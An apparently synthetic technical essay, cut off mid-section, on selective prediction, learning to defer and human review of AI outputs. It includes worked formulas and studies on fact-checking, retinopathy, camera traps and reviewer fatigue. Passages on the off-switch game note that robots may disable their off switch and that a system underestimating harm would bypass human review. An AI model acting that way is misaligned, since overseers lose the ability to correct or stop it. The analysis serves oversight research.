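# Abstention and learning to defer when humans cannot verify the deferred cases

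## What abstention and deferral are, and when humans cannot check

Some AI systems answer only the cases they are confident about and hand the rest to a person. For example, a fact-checking model might read a sentence written by a chatbot, search the web for evidence, and rate the sentence accurate or inaccurate with a confidence score. The system uses the model's rating if the score is high and otherwise sends the sentence to a person. That person also has a search engine, but has no special training in fact-checking and no better grounds for a verdict than the model had. The system still records the person's answer as verified.

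Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a system much like this at Google DeepMind and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's model Gemini. Their model rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict. The system kept the model's rating wherever confidence exceeded 0.62. Several people hired through an online platform rated each of the remaining 280 sentences, and the majority verdict decided the rating.

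Abstention is when a model declines to answer a case, whatever happens to the case next. Deferral is when the model abstains and hands the case to a human, whose answer the system then uses. The fact-checker uses selective prediction, in which a model answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold. In learning to defer, a designer trains the handover rule so that a case goes to the human when the human is likely to do better on it than the model.

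Three measures describe how such a scheme performs. Coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, meaning it uses the model's answer. In this study it accepted 1,638 of 1,918, or 85%. Selective risk is the model's error rate on the accepted cases, which was just under 8%, calculated from the study's totals. System error is the error rate over all the sentences, counting mistakes by both the model and the human. It was 10.7%, against 12.3% for the model alone.

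The improvement came entirely from the 280 deferred sentences, where people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Unlike the person in the opening example, these raters were better placed than the model. They still found the deferred sentences hard, since their majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time over the whole set. If the raters had only matched the model's accuracy on the 280, system error would have gone back to 12.3%. If they had been right only half the time, it would have risen to about 13.8%, which is worse than having no humans at all. Coverage and selective risk would be the same in every case, because neither measure depends on the human's answers.

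### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of abstention is older than most of machine learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which poor printing and noise in the device can corrupt. Chow treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer either weights the consequences of each decision beforehand and looks for the system with the lowest expected risk, or fixes how often the machine may reject a character and looks for the lowest error rate at that level. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace later work on rejection to Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between accuracy and rejection. That work assigns the same penalty to every rejection, which leads directly to a confidence threshold. A constant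 penalty is reasonable when a clerk retypes the rejected characters and always gets them right.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the definitions that later papers use. In its simplest form their selective classifier is a pair: a function $f$ that predicts, and a function $g$ that equals 1 when the system accepts the prediction and 0 when it rejects the input. Coverage is the average value of $g$, or $\phi = E[g(x)]$, and selective risk is

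$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss from predicting $f(x)$ when the right answer is $y$. Multiplying by $g$ removes every rejected case from the sum.

Lowering risk generally reduces coverage, and El-Yaniv and Wiener studied how much coverage can be lost. If a finite set of candidate classifiers includes a perfect one, a learner can guarantee zero errors by rejecting every input on which the candidates that fit its training data disagree. The share it rejects falls roughly as one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many candidates, the learner may have to reject far more. For linear classifiers, there is a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject everything, which would leave all the work to the human.

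*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the approach to deep networks. The user sets a target error rate, and an algorithm searches on labelled examples for a confidence threshold that meets it with a stated probability. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, the method guaranteed an error of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while accepting almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. The guarantee is strong, but it assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and it does not cover the rejected images. The paper offers a self-driving car as an application, in which the network disengages and alerts a driver who is "hopefully not sleeping at that time", but the mathematics does not account for the driver's competence.

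Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, put it there. Write $s_i = 1$ when the model passes case $i$ to a human and $s_i = 0$ when it predicts, and let $m_i$ be the model's answer. Older rejection methods minimise

$$\sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i, m_i) + s_i\,\gamma\right],$$

with a fixed penalty $\gamma$ for each rejection. Madras and colleagues replaced $\gamma$ with $\ell(y_i, d_i)$, the loss from the human's own answer $d_i$. The older method turns out to be the special case in which the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an oracle who never errs.

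Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the unpigmented kind. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse than the model at detecting unpigmented melanoma, a better system would keep those cases despite the model's uncertainty. They tested the method on simulated decision-makers because data on real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. The experiments therefore show that a system can exploit a pattern of human weakness when the data contain it, but they do not show that designers will have such data.

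The method also needs $y_i$, the right answer. Mozannar and Sontag's training data consist of an input, the true label and the expert's answer for each case. The true label, or ground truth, has to come from a source other than the person who receives the case.

### Three meanings of "cannot verify"

Where that label could come from, if people cannot check the model's answer, depends on what "cannot" means.

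In some settings, people are often wrong when they make a decision, but the correct answer becomes known later. For example, a doctor misreads a scan and a biopsy reveals the error the following week. A designer can use such past cases to compare the doctor with the model, calculate whether deferring to the doctor improves results, and train a rule that has the model keep the cases on which the doctor does worse. The same records can inform the choice of what help to offer the doctor.

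In other cases, a specialist could judge the answer but the person on shift cannot. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposes experiments on tasks where human specialists succeed but unaided humans and the general AI systems of the day fail. In a first trial, participants answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and from QuALITY, a reading test, under a time limit. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than participants without help. Where specialists exist, they can supply ground truth for a sample of cases, so measurement and training are still possible on a smaller scale. The difficulty is in deciding who should receive a case, what assistance to give, and whether an oversight method can bring a non-specialist close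 to the specialist's level.

The fact-checking study reports precise percentages, but it is relevant here because its ground truth was the verdict of other, higher-quality human raters. If those raters shared a blind spot with the model or with the ordinary raters, the study's figures would not show it.

In other cases, nobody can establish the answer, at the time or afterwards. Jain and colleagues suggest that moral reasoning may already lack reliable labels, and they expect labels to become harder to collect as models improve. Without the label $y_i$, nobody can compute system error, evaluate the learning-to-defer objective, or check calibration (whether stated confidence matches how often the system is right). This undermines the trigger, the training of the rule, and any safety claim about the finished scheme. It also forces designers to choose a safe default, the action (often refusal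 or delay) that a system takes when it has no trusted answer.

All three situations may well occur among the cases that a single scheme defers, and the person who opens a case cannot always tell which situation applies.

### Scalable oversight and Bainbridge's operator

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that unaided humans cannot judge reliably. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also suggest merely supervising a large number of outputs. These methods are needed because in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs and training strengthens what they approve. If they cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training rewards answers for looking good. The results include misleading statements and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The proposed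 remedies use AI to help people judge outputs, for example through critics that point out flaws or through debate between models.

Deferral concentrates this problem in the cases sent to humans. Suppose the fact-checker's ratings are used to train another model. Human raters see only the sentences the automatic rater was least sure about, so their mistakes enter the training data where the automatic rater offers the least evidence to correct them.

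*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a similar pattern in process plants, with examples from aircraft flight decks. A designer who thinks the operator is unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has planned support for. Automating the easy parts of the job can also make the hard parts harder, because skills fade without use and an operator who has not been running the process has no current picture of what it is doing. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than average.

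Bainbridge argues that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not adequate to make them, a human monitor who must say which ones are acceptable "has been given an impossible task".

Deferral avoids part of the problem Bainbridge described, because the model flags the cases that need attention and nobody has to watch a dial for hours. But someone must still monitor the accepted cases to notice if high confidence stops meaning high accuracy. A steady flow of work can also keep skills up. In the fact-checking study, the unaided accuracy of individual raters rose from 75.1% in the first round of experiments to 82.7% in the last, after more practice. A doctor who sees two deferred scans a month gets less practice than those raters did, and so is closer to Bainbridge's operator.

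### The dispute over deferral as a safety mechanism

Researchers tend to treat abstention as a safeguard in its own right. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, presents selective prediction as central to trustworthy machine learning. The model withholds a decision that is likely to be wrong, and the case goes to a human expert or a more powerful model, or more data is collected. Montreuil, in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, proposes deferring to experts to address failures on difficult or unfamiliar inputs. For language models, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) goes further and makes abstention "the primary control point", arguing that correction comes too late once the model has issued an unsupported statement.

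This position is most convincing when nothing more needs to be done after the model abstains. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) counts refusals on safety grounds as abstention, along with responses withheld because a query is ambiguous or beyond the model's knowledge. If a model declines to help someone build a weapon, no human needs to take over, but if it declines to read a patient's scan, someone still has to read it. Abstention can also be harmful in itself. Rabanser shows that a dishonest operator can deny service to chosen groups of users by lowering the model's confidence for them, while overall performance stays high. The safeguard also works only if the model abstains when it should. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), language models still do this poorly in large-scale evaluations across many kinds of unanswerable question, and fine-tuning can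 make them worse.

The opposing view is that deferral moves the hard problem to the human and then leaves the human's errors out of the count. Bainbridge makes the best argument for this view, and the fact-checker example supports it, since the selective risk is 8% whether people get 71% or 50% of the deferred sentences right. Learning to defer partly answers the objection, because it counts the human's errors and keeps cases on which the human would do worse than the model. But the model's answers to those cases were doubtful to begin with, and if the human's answers are also poor, no rule for choosing between them will produce a good one.

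Jain and colleagues take a third position, in which deferral determines which cases people review with AI help. People with AI help did not surpass the model across the full set of sentences, but they did on the low-confidence ones. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when raters saw the model's search results and quoted evidence but not its verdict, up from 89.3% with unaided raters. On this account, the deferral trigger finds the cases where help is useful, and any safety the scheme provides comes from that help.

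That is the most modest of the three positions and has the most direct evidence, though the evidence comes from a single task. The team chose its threshold on the same sentences it reported results for, and some of the later gain may reflect practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. More important for the person in the opening example, the raters already did better than the model on the deferred sentences before they received any help. The fact-checking result leaves open whether assistance can give people this advantage when they start without it, which is a question for scalable oversight.

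## Calculating what handing a case to a human is worth

A deferral scheme changes the outcome only on the cases it defers. On all the others the system gives the model's answer, as it would have done with no human involved. Let $d$ be the share of cases deferred, $a_H$ the human's accuracy on those cases, and $a_M$ the accuracy the model would have had on the same cases. If the model's accuracy on the accepted cases is $A$, the system's accuracy is $(1-d)A + d\,a_H$, and the model alone would have scored $(1-d)A + d\,a_M$. The difference is

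$$\text{gain} = d\,(a_H - a_M).$$

In the fact-checking study, a deferred share of 14.6% and a human lead of 10.8 percentage points give a gain of 1.6 points.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. It defers the 200 it is least sure of, of which it would have gotten 120 (60%) right. It gets 780 of the other 800 right. The combined total is then 780 plus however many of the 200 the human gets right.

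| Human accuracy on deferred cases | Deferred cases right | System accuracy | Gain over the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 98% | +8 points |
| 85% | 170 | 95% | +5 points |
| 60% | 120 | 90% | none |
| 45% | 90 | 87% | −3 points |

Coverage is 80% and selective risk 2.5% in every row.

The human's overall accuracy does not appear in the formula, and it can be badly misleading. Suppose one reviewer would be right on 85% of all 1,000 cases: 95% of those the model accepts and 45% of those it defers. Deferring to this reviewer lowers the system's accuracy to 87%. A second reviewer would be right on only 70% of all cases but on 85% of the deferred ones, and raises the system's accuracy to 95%. A manager who hired on overall accuracy would choose the first reviewer, leaving the system eight percentage points less accurate than it would be with the second.

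Overall accuracy does matter if the alternative is to give every case to the human. The gain over the human alone is $(1-d)$ times the difference between the model's accuracy and the human's on the accepted cases. With the first reviewer, the gain is two percentage points, because the system scores 87% and the reviewer alone scores 85%. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the scheme beats unaided humans even though it does worse than the model alone.

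The formula also treats the model as fixed. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case where training the model to complement the human would increase the gain. Their data contain two groups, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, its line is a compromise between the two groups and probably won't separate the classes in either. If an expert can classify the larger group perfectly, it is better to fit the model only to the smaller group.

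### When to defer a single case

The average gain from deferring can be positive even when the system should have kept some of the deferred cases. Suppose the 200 deferred cases fall into two halves, and the model is 60% accurate on both. The human is right on 90% of the first half and 40% of the second. Deferring all 200 gains 30 right answers and loses 20, so accuracy rises by one point. Deferring only the first half would raise it by three points.

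Chow's rule, with its fixed penalty for abstaining, takes no account of the human's accuracy. If the penalty is $c$, a wrong answer costs 1 and the model's top class probability is $p$, then answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, and the system should abstain when

$$p < 1-c.$$

With $c = 0.1$, it abstains whenever the model is less than 90% sure.

Once a human answers the deferred cases, the loss from abstaining is the chance that the human is wrong. Write $Y$ for the right answer, $M$ for the human's answer and $x$ for what the model sees of the case. Mozannar and Sontag prove that system error is lowest when the system defers if

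$$P(M=Y \mid x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(Y=y \mid x),$$

that is, if the human is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. Their framework also allows a charge $k(x)$ for the human's time. The full loss from deferring is then $1 - P(M=Y \mid x) + k(x)$, and Chow's $c$ stands in for this whole expression.

A constant $c$ therefore combines the human's error rate with the cost of the human's time, and holds both fixed across cases. A designer who sets $c = 0.1$ because a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake has assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. If the model is 70% sure of its answer and the human has a 55% chance of being right, Chow's rule defers the case, even though the expected loss from deferring is 0.55 (0.45 for the human's errors plus 0.1 for the review), against 0.3 for using the model's answer. The optimal rule would keep the model's answer here, but it can defer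 a case on which the model is 95% sure if the human is even more likely to be right and the review cost is low enough, so no threshold on the model's confidence alone can reproduce it.

The optimal rule has a consequence that matters for people who cannot check the answer. Suppose the human sees only what the model sees, and the model's probabilities are exactly right. The human's chance of being right is then

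$$P(M=Y \mid x) = \sum_k P(M=k \mid x)\,P(Y=k \mid x),$$

which is a weighted average of the class probabilities and cannot exceed the largest of them. Deferral would never help. For a gain, the human must either know something the model does not, such as a patient's history, or face a model whose probabilities are wrong. The fact-checker who has the same search engine as the model can contribute only in the second way, by making better use of the same evidence.

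Applying the rule also requires an estimate of $P(M=Y \mid x)$, which can be poor. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds one output to the network for deferral. If $q$ is the human's chance of being right, the ideal value of that output is $q/(1+q)$, so a designer can calculate $q$ from the output. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that nothing keeps the output below one half, and any output above one half implies a $q$ greater than 1. When they simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes of image and 20% on five others, the estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images.

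Capping the estimates at 1 makes the expert appear never to err on a large group of cases. Verma and Nalisnick trained a separate yes-or-no output to predict whether the expert would be right, and the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy fell from 7.6 points with capping to 3.0. The original method may still defer the right cases, because that depends only on which output is largest, but its outputs can't be used to calculate the expected gain from deferring.

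### Benchmarks that leave out the human

Research on medical AI often reports a referral curve, which plots a model's performance against the share of cases it sends to a doctor. *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) used such curves to simulate referral to experts. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended that work. The models in both papers check photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness.

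In the Oxford benchmark, these curves show the model's accuracy on the cases it doesn't refer. For each referral rate, Band and colleagues remove the images on which the model is least certain and score it on the rest. They don't count the referred cases as correct or use any doctors' answers in the score.

Dropping the referred cases is more cautious than counting them all as correct, though the difference can be small. In the 1,000-case example, the curve would show 97.5% accuracy at a referral rate of 20%, and counting every referred case as correct would give 98%. Treating the 97.5% as the accuracy of the whole system assumes that the human is also right on 97.5% of the referred cases.

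One of the better methods in the benchmark, Monte Carlo dropout, estimates uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off. Its accuracy was 90.9% on all the images and 97.4% on the half with the lowest estimated uncertainty, so its accuracy on the other half must have been about 84.4%. Referral would improve overall accuracy only if a doctor did better than that on those images, and the benchmark gives no accuracy figure for doctors. Its ground truth is itself a medical expert's grade for each image, and Band and colleagues note that some of the labels are wrong.

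The omission affects the practical advice. Where the curve keeps rising, Band and colleagues conclude that the best referral rate is the highest the clinic can accept. That rate maximises accuracy on the images the model keeps, but it maximises the accuracy of the diagnoses patients receive only if doctors do better than the model on every extra batch of images referred to them, including the later ones on which the model was fairly sure.

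The curves still show whether a model refers the cases it is more likely to get wrong. Band and colleagues trained models on American images and tested them on images from India, taken with different equipment. For most methods, referring more cases made the model worse at ranking diseased eyes above healthy ones among those it kept. A standard network without any special uncertainty method was 86.2% accurate on all the Indian images and 87.6% on the half it kept. This implies about 84.8% on the half it referred, so those images were only slightly harder for it than the rest. Overall human accuracy is the right figure for the gain formula only when the trigger does no better than chance, because the deferred cases are then a random sample.

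Some evaluations assume a perfect reviewer. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) studied toxic comment moderation in which a model sent between 0.1% and 20% of comments to a moderator. It scored the combined system with Oracle-Model Collaborative AUROC, where the "oracle" is the moderator. Such scores are an upper bound on what the scheme could achieve. They can show that one trigger finds more of the model's errors than another, but a real moderator would correct only some of those extra errors.

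### Asking before acting

When an AI system takes actions, a wrong decision can do much more harm than a right one does good, so counting errors is not enough. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a robot that does not know an action's value to a human, $U$. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

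If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive.

To see what happens with a fallible human, split the robot's expectation into two parts. Let $P$ be the expected benefit, meaning the probability that the action is good multiplied by how good it would then be, and let $N$ be the expected harm, calculated the same way. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. The three options are then worth:

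- acting: $P - N$
- refusing: $0$
- asking: $(1-e)P - eN$

Asking beats acting when $(1-e)P - eN > P - N$, which simplifies to $e < N/(P+N)$. It beats refusing when $(1-e)P > eN$, or $e < P/(P+N)$. Both conditions hold only if

$$e < \frac{\min(P,N)}{P+N}.$$

With $P=3$ and $N=1$, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth $3-4e$. Asking a human who never errs is worth 3, and asking one who errs 10% of the time is worth 2.6. At an error rate of 25%, asking is worth the same as acting, and at 40% it is worth 1.4.

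The limit is never higher than one half, which it reaches when benefit and harm are equal. A human who decides by tossing a coin is therefore never worth asking. The limit becomes very strict when the expected harm is small. With $P=99$ and $N=1$, the human must be wrong less than 1% of the time, because almost every mistake will block something useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

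This calculation assumes that the human's errors do not depend on the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume something more favourable. Their human allows an action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means worse judgement and the $e$ in this expression is the mathematical constant. Such a person wavers over actions that hardly matter and almost never allows a disaster. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of asking over the better alternative is

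$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\text{slope of the approval curve}] - |\mu|\,P(\text{human overrides the robot}).$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply the human's approval changes with the action's value. The second term is the loss that the human's interventions would cause if they were unrelated to that value.

People who cannot verify an action may err in the opposite way, because a serious flaw can be the hardest to see. Keep $P=3$ and $N=1$, and suppose the harm comes from the 1% of actions that are very dangerous. A reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of the good actions and misses 90% of the dangerous ones. This reviewer is right about 94% of the time, yet asking is worth $0.95 \times 3 - 0.9 \times 1 = 1.95$, slightly less than acting without review. Judged by an average error rate of 6%, the reviewer would easily have passed the test above. For actions, a designer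 needs separate error rates for good and bad proposals, with each mistake weighted by how much value it loses.

Later work relaxed other assumptions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) reworked it so that the robot's best action is easy to calculate for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference and the robot learns from it. If the human is not fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch, and an uncertain robot may do so too.

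Letting a system do this calculation for itself is risky because $P$ and $N$ are its own estimates. Suppose the true values are 3 and 1, but the system estimates the expected harm, $N$, at 0.1. It will ask the human only if their error rate is below about 3%, so it will bypass a reviewer who errs 10% of the time, even though asking that reviewer is worth 2.6 and acting is worth 2.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this trade-off when a human gives a robot repeated orders. The human knows what they want but sometimes orders the wrong thing, and the robot tries to infer their preferences from the orders. If the robot's model of the human is correct, the best policy never does worse on average than blind obedience, and it is the same as blind obedience only when the human is perfectly rational. The worse the human's orders, the more the robot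 eventually gains by departing from them, though it learns more slowly because the orders are noisier evidence.

The result reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. The robot then obeys too little and can do worse than one that follows every order. If the model instead includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more and still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues suggest erring on the side of obedience. They also propose treating frequent disagreement with first orders as a warning sign that the model is missing something, because a robot that uses maximum likelihood, a standard method of inference, should follow nearly every first order it receives.

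This supports keeping a human in the loop even when the human's measured error rate is above the limit, if the system's estimates are in doubt. But the argument depends on the human having information the robot lacks. The model assumes that the human knows their own preferences, which is often reasonable. A reviewer judging whether a long piece of code is safe lacks a fact about the code, so the case for obeying that reviewer is much weaker.

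### Workload and fatigue

The calculations so far treat human accuracy as fixed, but it may fall as the system sends more cases. Write $a_H(d)$ for the human's accuracy when the share deferred is $d$, and $m(d)$ for the model's accuracy on the next case it would defer. Deferring slightly more changes the gain at a rate of

$$a_H(d) - m(d) + d\,a_H'(d).$$

The first two terms compare the human and the model on the extra case. The last term applies to every case already in the reviewer's queue, and it is negative if extra work tires the reviewer.

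In the earlier example, the model defers 200 of 1,000 cases to a human who is right on 85% of them, for a system accuracy of 95%. If the model defers 200 more cases, 190 of which it would have got right, and the human stays at 85%, system accuracy falls to 93% because the model was better on the new cases. If the added workload also lowers the human's accuracy to 75% on all 400, system accuracy falls to 89%, below the 90% the model achieves alone.

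There is some evidence of declines this large. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. But time of day is only a rough stand-in for workload. Practice can also improve performance, as it may have done for the fact-checking raters.

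*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects in a simulated expert. The expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, peaks, then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a floor. Only cases sent to the expert add to fatigue. In experiments with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the expert's accuracy peaks at between 80% and 100% and can fall to between 40% and 50%. The model's accuracy is 65%, so the expert is more accurate than the model at its peak but less accurate when exhausted. The system learned to account for workload and outperformed earlier deferral methods at every level of coverage. Sharing the cases between the model and the expert also worked better than giving them all to either one.

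The simulated expert in that study is equally likely to err on every image at a given level of fatigue. The experiments therefore show the benefit of saving a person's attention when that person is otherwise equally good on hard and easy cases. They do not cover people who do worst on the cases the model defers.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) modelled the approval of AI coding agents' actions, such as deleting files or deploying software. A language model and some fixed rules gave each of 125 actions a risk score, and the system escalated those above a threshold to a human. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, after which reliability fell by two percentage points with each review until it reached 20%. As escalation increased, the share of dangerous actions that got through first fell and then rose.

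| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real reviewers. The curve is steep, taking only 40 reviews to go from perfect to missing four dangerous actions in five. Turan also chose difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary use most requests would probably be harmless, so automatic approval could save more of the reviewer's attention. The model also still assumes an infallible reviewer until fatigue begins. The qualitative point seems sound to the extent that reviewers do tire, but the percentages can't be used to set a real threshold.

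AI agents make the problem more pressing because they can produce requests faster than people can read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation". Repeated requests for approval make reviewers less careful until they respond by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before any visible failure.

Workload also causes delay. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that shares a queue of experts. Deferring a question has a marginal cost $C$, which includes the expert's time and the extra waiting it causes for later questions. If a wrong answer has cost $c_e$, the best policy defers when the model's accuracy at its current confidence level is below $1 - C/c_e$. This is Chow's rule with a value of $c$ that changes with the backlog. It still leaves out human error, because the paper's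 experts always answer correctly. If they erred at a rate $e$, the threshold would drop to $1 - e - C/c_e$. Their mistakes would also distort the system's estimate of the language model's accuracy, which is based on the experts' answers.

A system that adapts to a tiring human needs some way to track the human's performance. Mou and colleagues extend the optimal rule by letting the human's chance of being right vary over time, and their network estimates that chance partly from whether the human's most recent answers were correct. This information is available only for deferred cases whose answers someone later verifies. Zhang and colleagues instead use the number of cases the human has handled, which any system can count, so their method can run where nobody checks the answers. However, the curve that links this number to accuracy has to come from other tasks, where the answers could be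 checked.

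## Measuring how well people judge deferred cases

The gain formula requires the human's accuracy on the deferred cases, which designers rarely have. Instead, they usually have a record of how accurately people judged ordinary cases before any model was involved. This record can mislead because deferred cases are harder and because people may judge differently when they know a machine has passed a case to them.

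A direct measurement takes four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the cases the trigger defers, without adjusting the mix.
2. Give them to the people who will do the job, with the tools, time limit and hand-over message they will have in practice.
3. Save the answer the model would have given to each of these cases.
4. Score the people and the model against ground truth that came from neither of them.

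Saving the model's withheld answers costs almost nothing, and without them nobody can tell whether the human improved on the model.

### Corrections, new errors and error overlap

Let $r$ be the share of deferred cases that the model gets wrong and the human gets right, and $s$ the share that the model gets right and the human gets wrong. The cases on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out, so

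$$a_H - a_M = r - s \quad\text{and}\quad \text{gain} = d\,(r-s).$$

Perfect routing, which picks the correct answer whenever either of the two is right, would score $a_M + r$ on the deferred cases. This ceiling falls short of 100% by the share of cases that both get wrong.

Error overlap is the degree to which humans and the model are wrong on the same cases. A simple way to measure it is to work out the human's accuracy twice: $h_1$ on the cases the model gets right and $h_0$ on the cases it gets wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the two figures are equal. If their errors overlap, $h_0$ is lower, and people do worst where the system most needs them. Since $r = (1-a_M)h_0$ and $s = a_M(1-h_1)$, deferral raises accuracy only if

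$$a_M < \frac{h_0}{h_0 + 1 - h_1}.$$

Suppose people are right on 80% of the cases the model gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. The break-even point is then a model accuracy of 67% on the deferred cases. Deferring helps a little if the model is 60% accurate on those cases and does harm if it is 70% accurate.

The ceiling can overstate what a trigger could achieve when there are only two possible answers. Someone tossing a coin is right on half of the model's errors, so perfect routing between a coin and a model that is 60% accurate would score 80%. No real trigger could reach that, because nothing about a case predicts how the coin will land. Asking several people about each case helps identify the cases a better trigger might find, which are those that most people get right and the model gets wrong.

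The sample also has to be fairly large. If one person judges each of $n$ cases, the 95% margin of error on the human's lead is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r+s-(r-s)^2}{n}}.$$

When only one of the human and the model is right on 40% of the deferred cases, distinguishing a five-point lead in accuracy from zero takes about 610 deferred cases. A model that defers 1% of its cases has to process about 61,000 to produce that many.

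### Past accuracy and accuracy on deferred images

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared the two kinds of figure using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat trigger the cameras so often that about seven in ten images contain no animal. A model filters out the empty images and defers those whose score falls within an uncertain range, which the team set so that the model would defer about 1% of images.

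On past labels, individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate and the model 97.2%. Perfect routing between them would have scored 99.4%, so both were wrong on 0.6% of images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 0.1%. The past labels already contained a sign that the errors overlapped heavily.

The team then recruited 198 people online and showed them 80 images that the model had deferred. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they received no information from the model about an image, and 61.9% of the time when a message said that the model had deferred.

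Harder images don't explain all of the fall from 96.1%. The past labels came from citizen-science volunteers, while the participants were paid newcomers with a short training session. The team also chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half, but in the full test set it was right on 57.7% of the images it deferred.

The results can be adjusted for this, because Bondi and colleagues also report that people were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and on 50.5% of those it got wrong. With two possible answers, 50.5% is no better than guessing. Weighting the two figures by the natural mix of these images gives people an accuracy of about 59.6%, so they would beat the model by roughly two percentage points on the deferred images. The model defers only about one image in a hundred, so the gain over the whole collection would be less than 0.02 of a percentage point.

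These two figures average to 58.4%, the score for people who saw no message, so the adjustment probably understates how well reviewers who saw the message would do. If the message also added its 3.5 points in the natural mix, their lead over the model would rise from two points to over five, and most of the benefit of deferring would come from the one-sentence message.

Besides accuracy, the scheme was meant to save time. The team estimated that reviewing only the deferred images would take about 3 hours a month, compared with 302 hours for all of them. That saving is a strong reason to use the model and have people review fewer images, but it is little evidence of how well they judge the ones they see.

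The study used the volunteers' consensus as ground truth. If most volunteers missed a distant animal, the image would be labeled empty, and a model that detected the animal would be marked wrong. The team cites earlier work in which the consensus agreed with experts on 96% of images. Any mistakes are likely to be concentrated among the hardest images, where the comparison depends on a difference of a few points.

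### How the hand-over message changes the answer

Each participant in the camera-trap study saw 20 images under each of four conditions: no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, and both. Telling participants about the deferral raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%. Showing them the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%.

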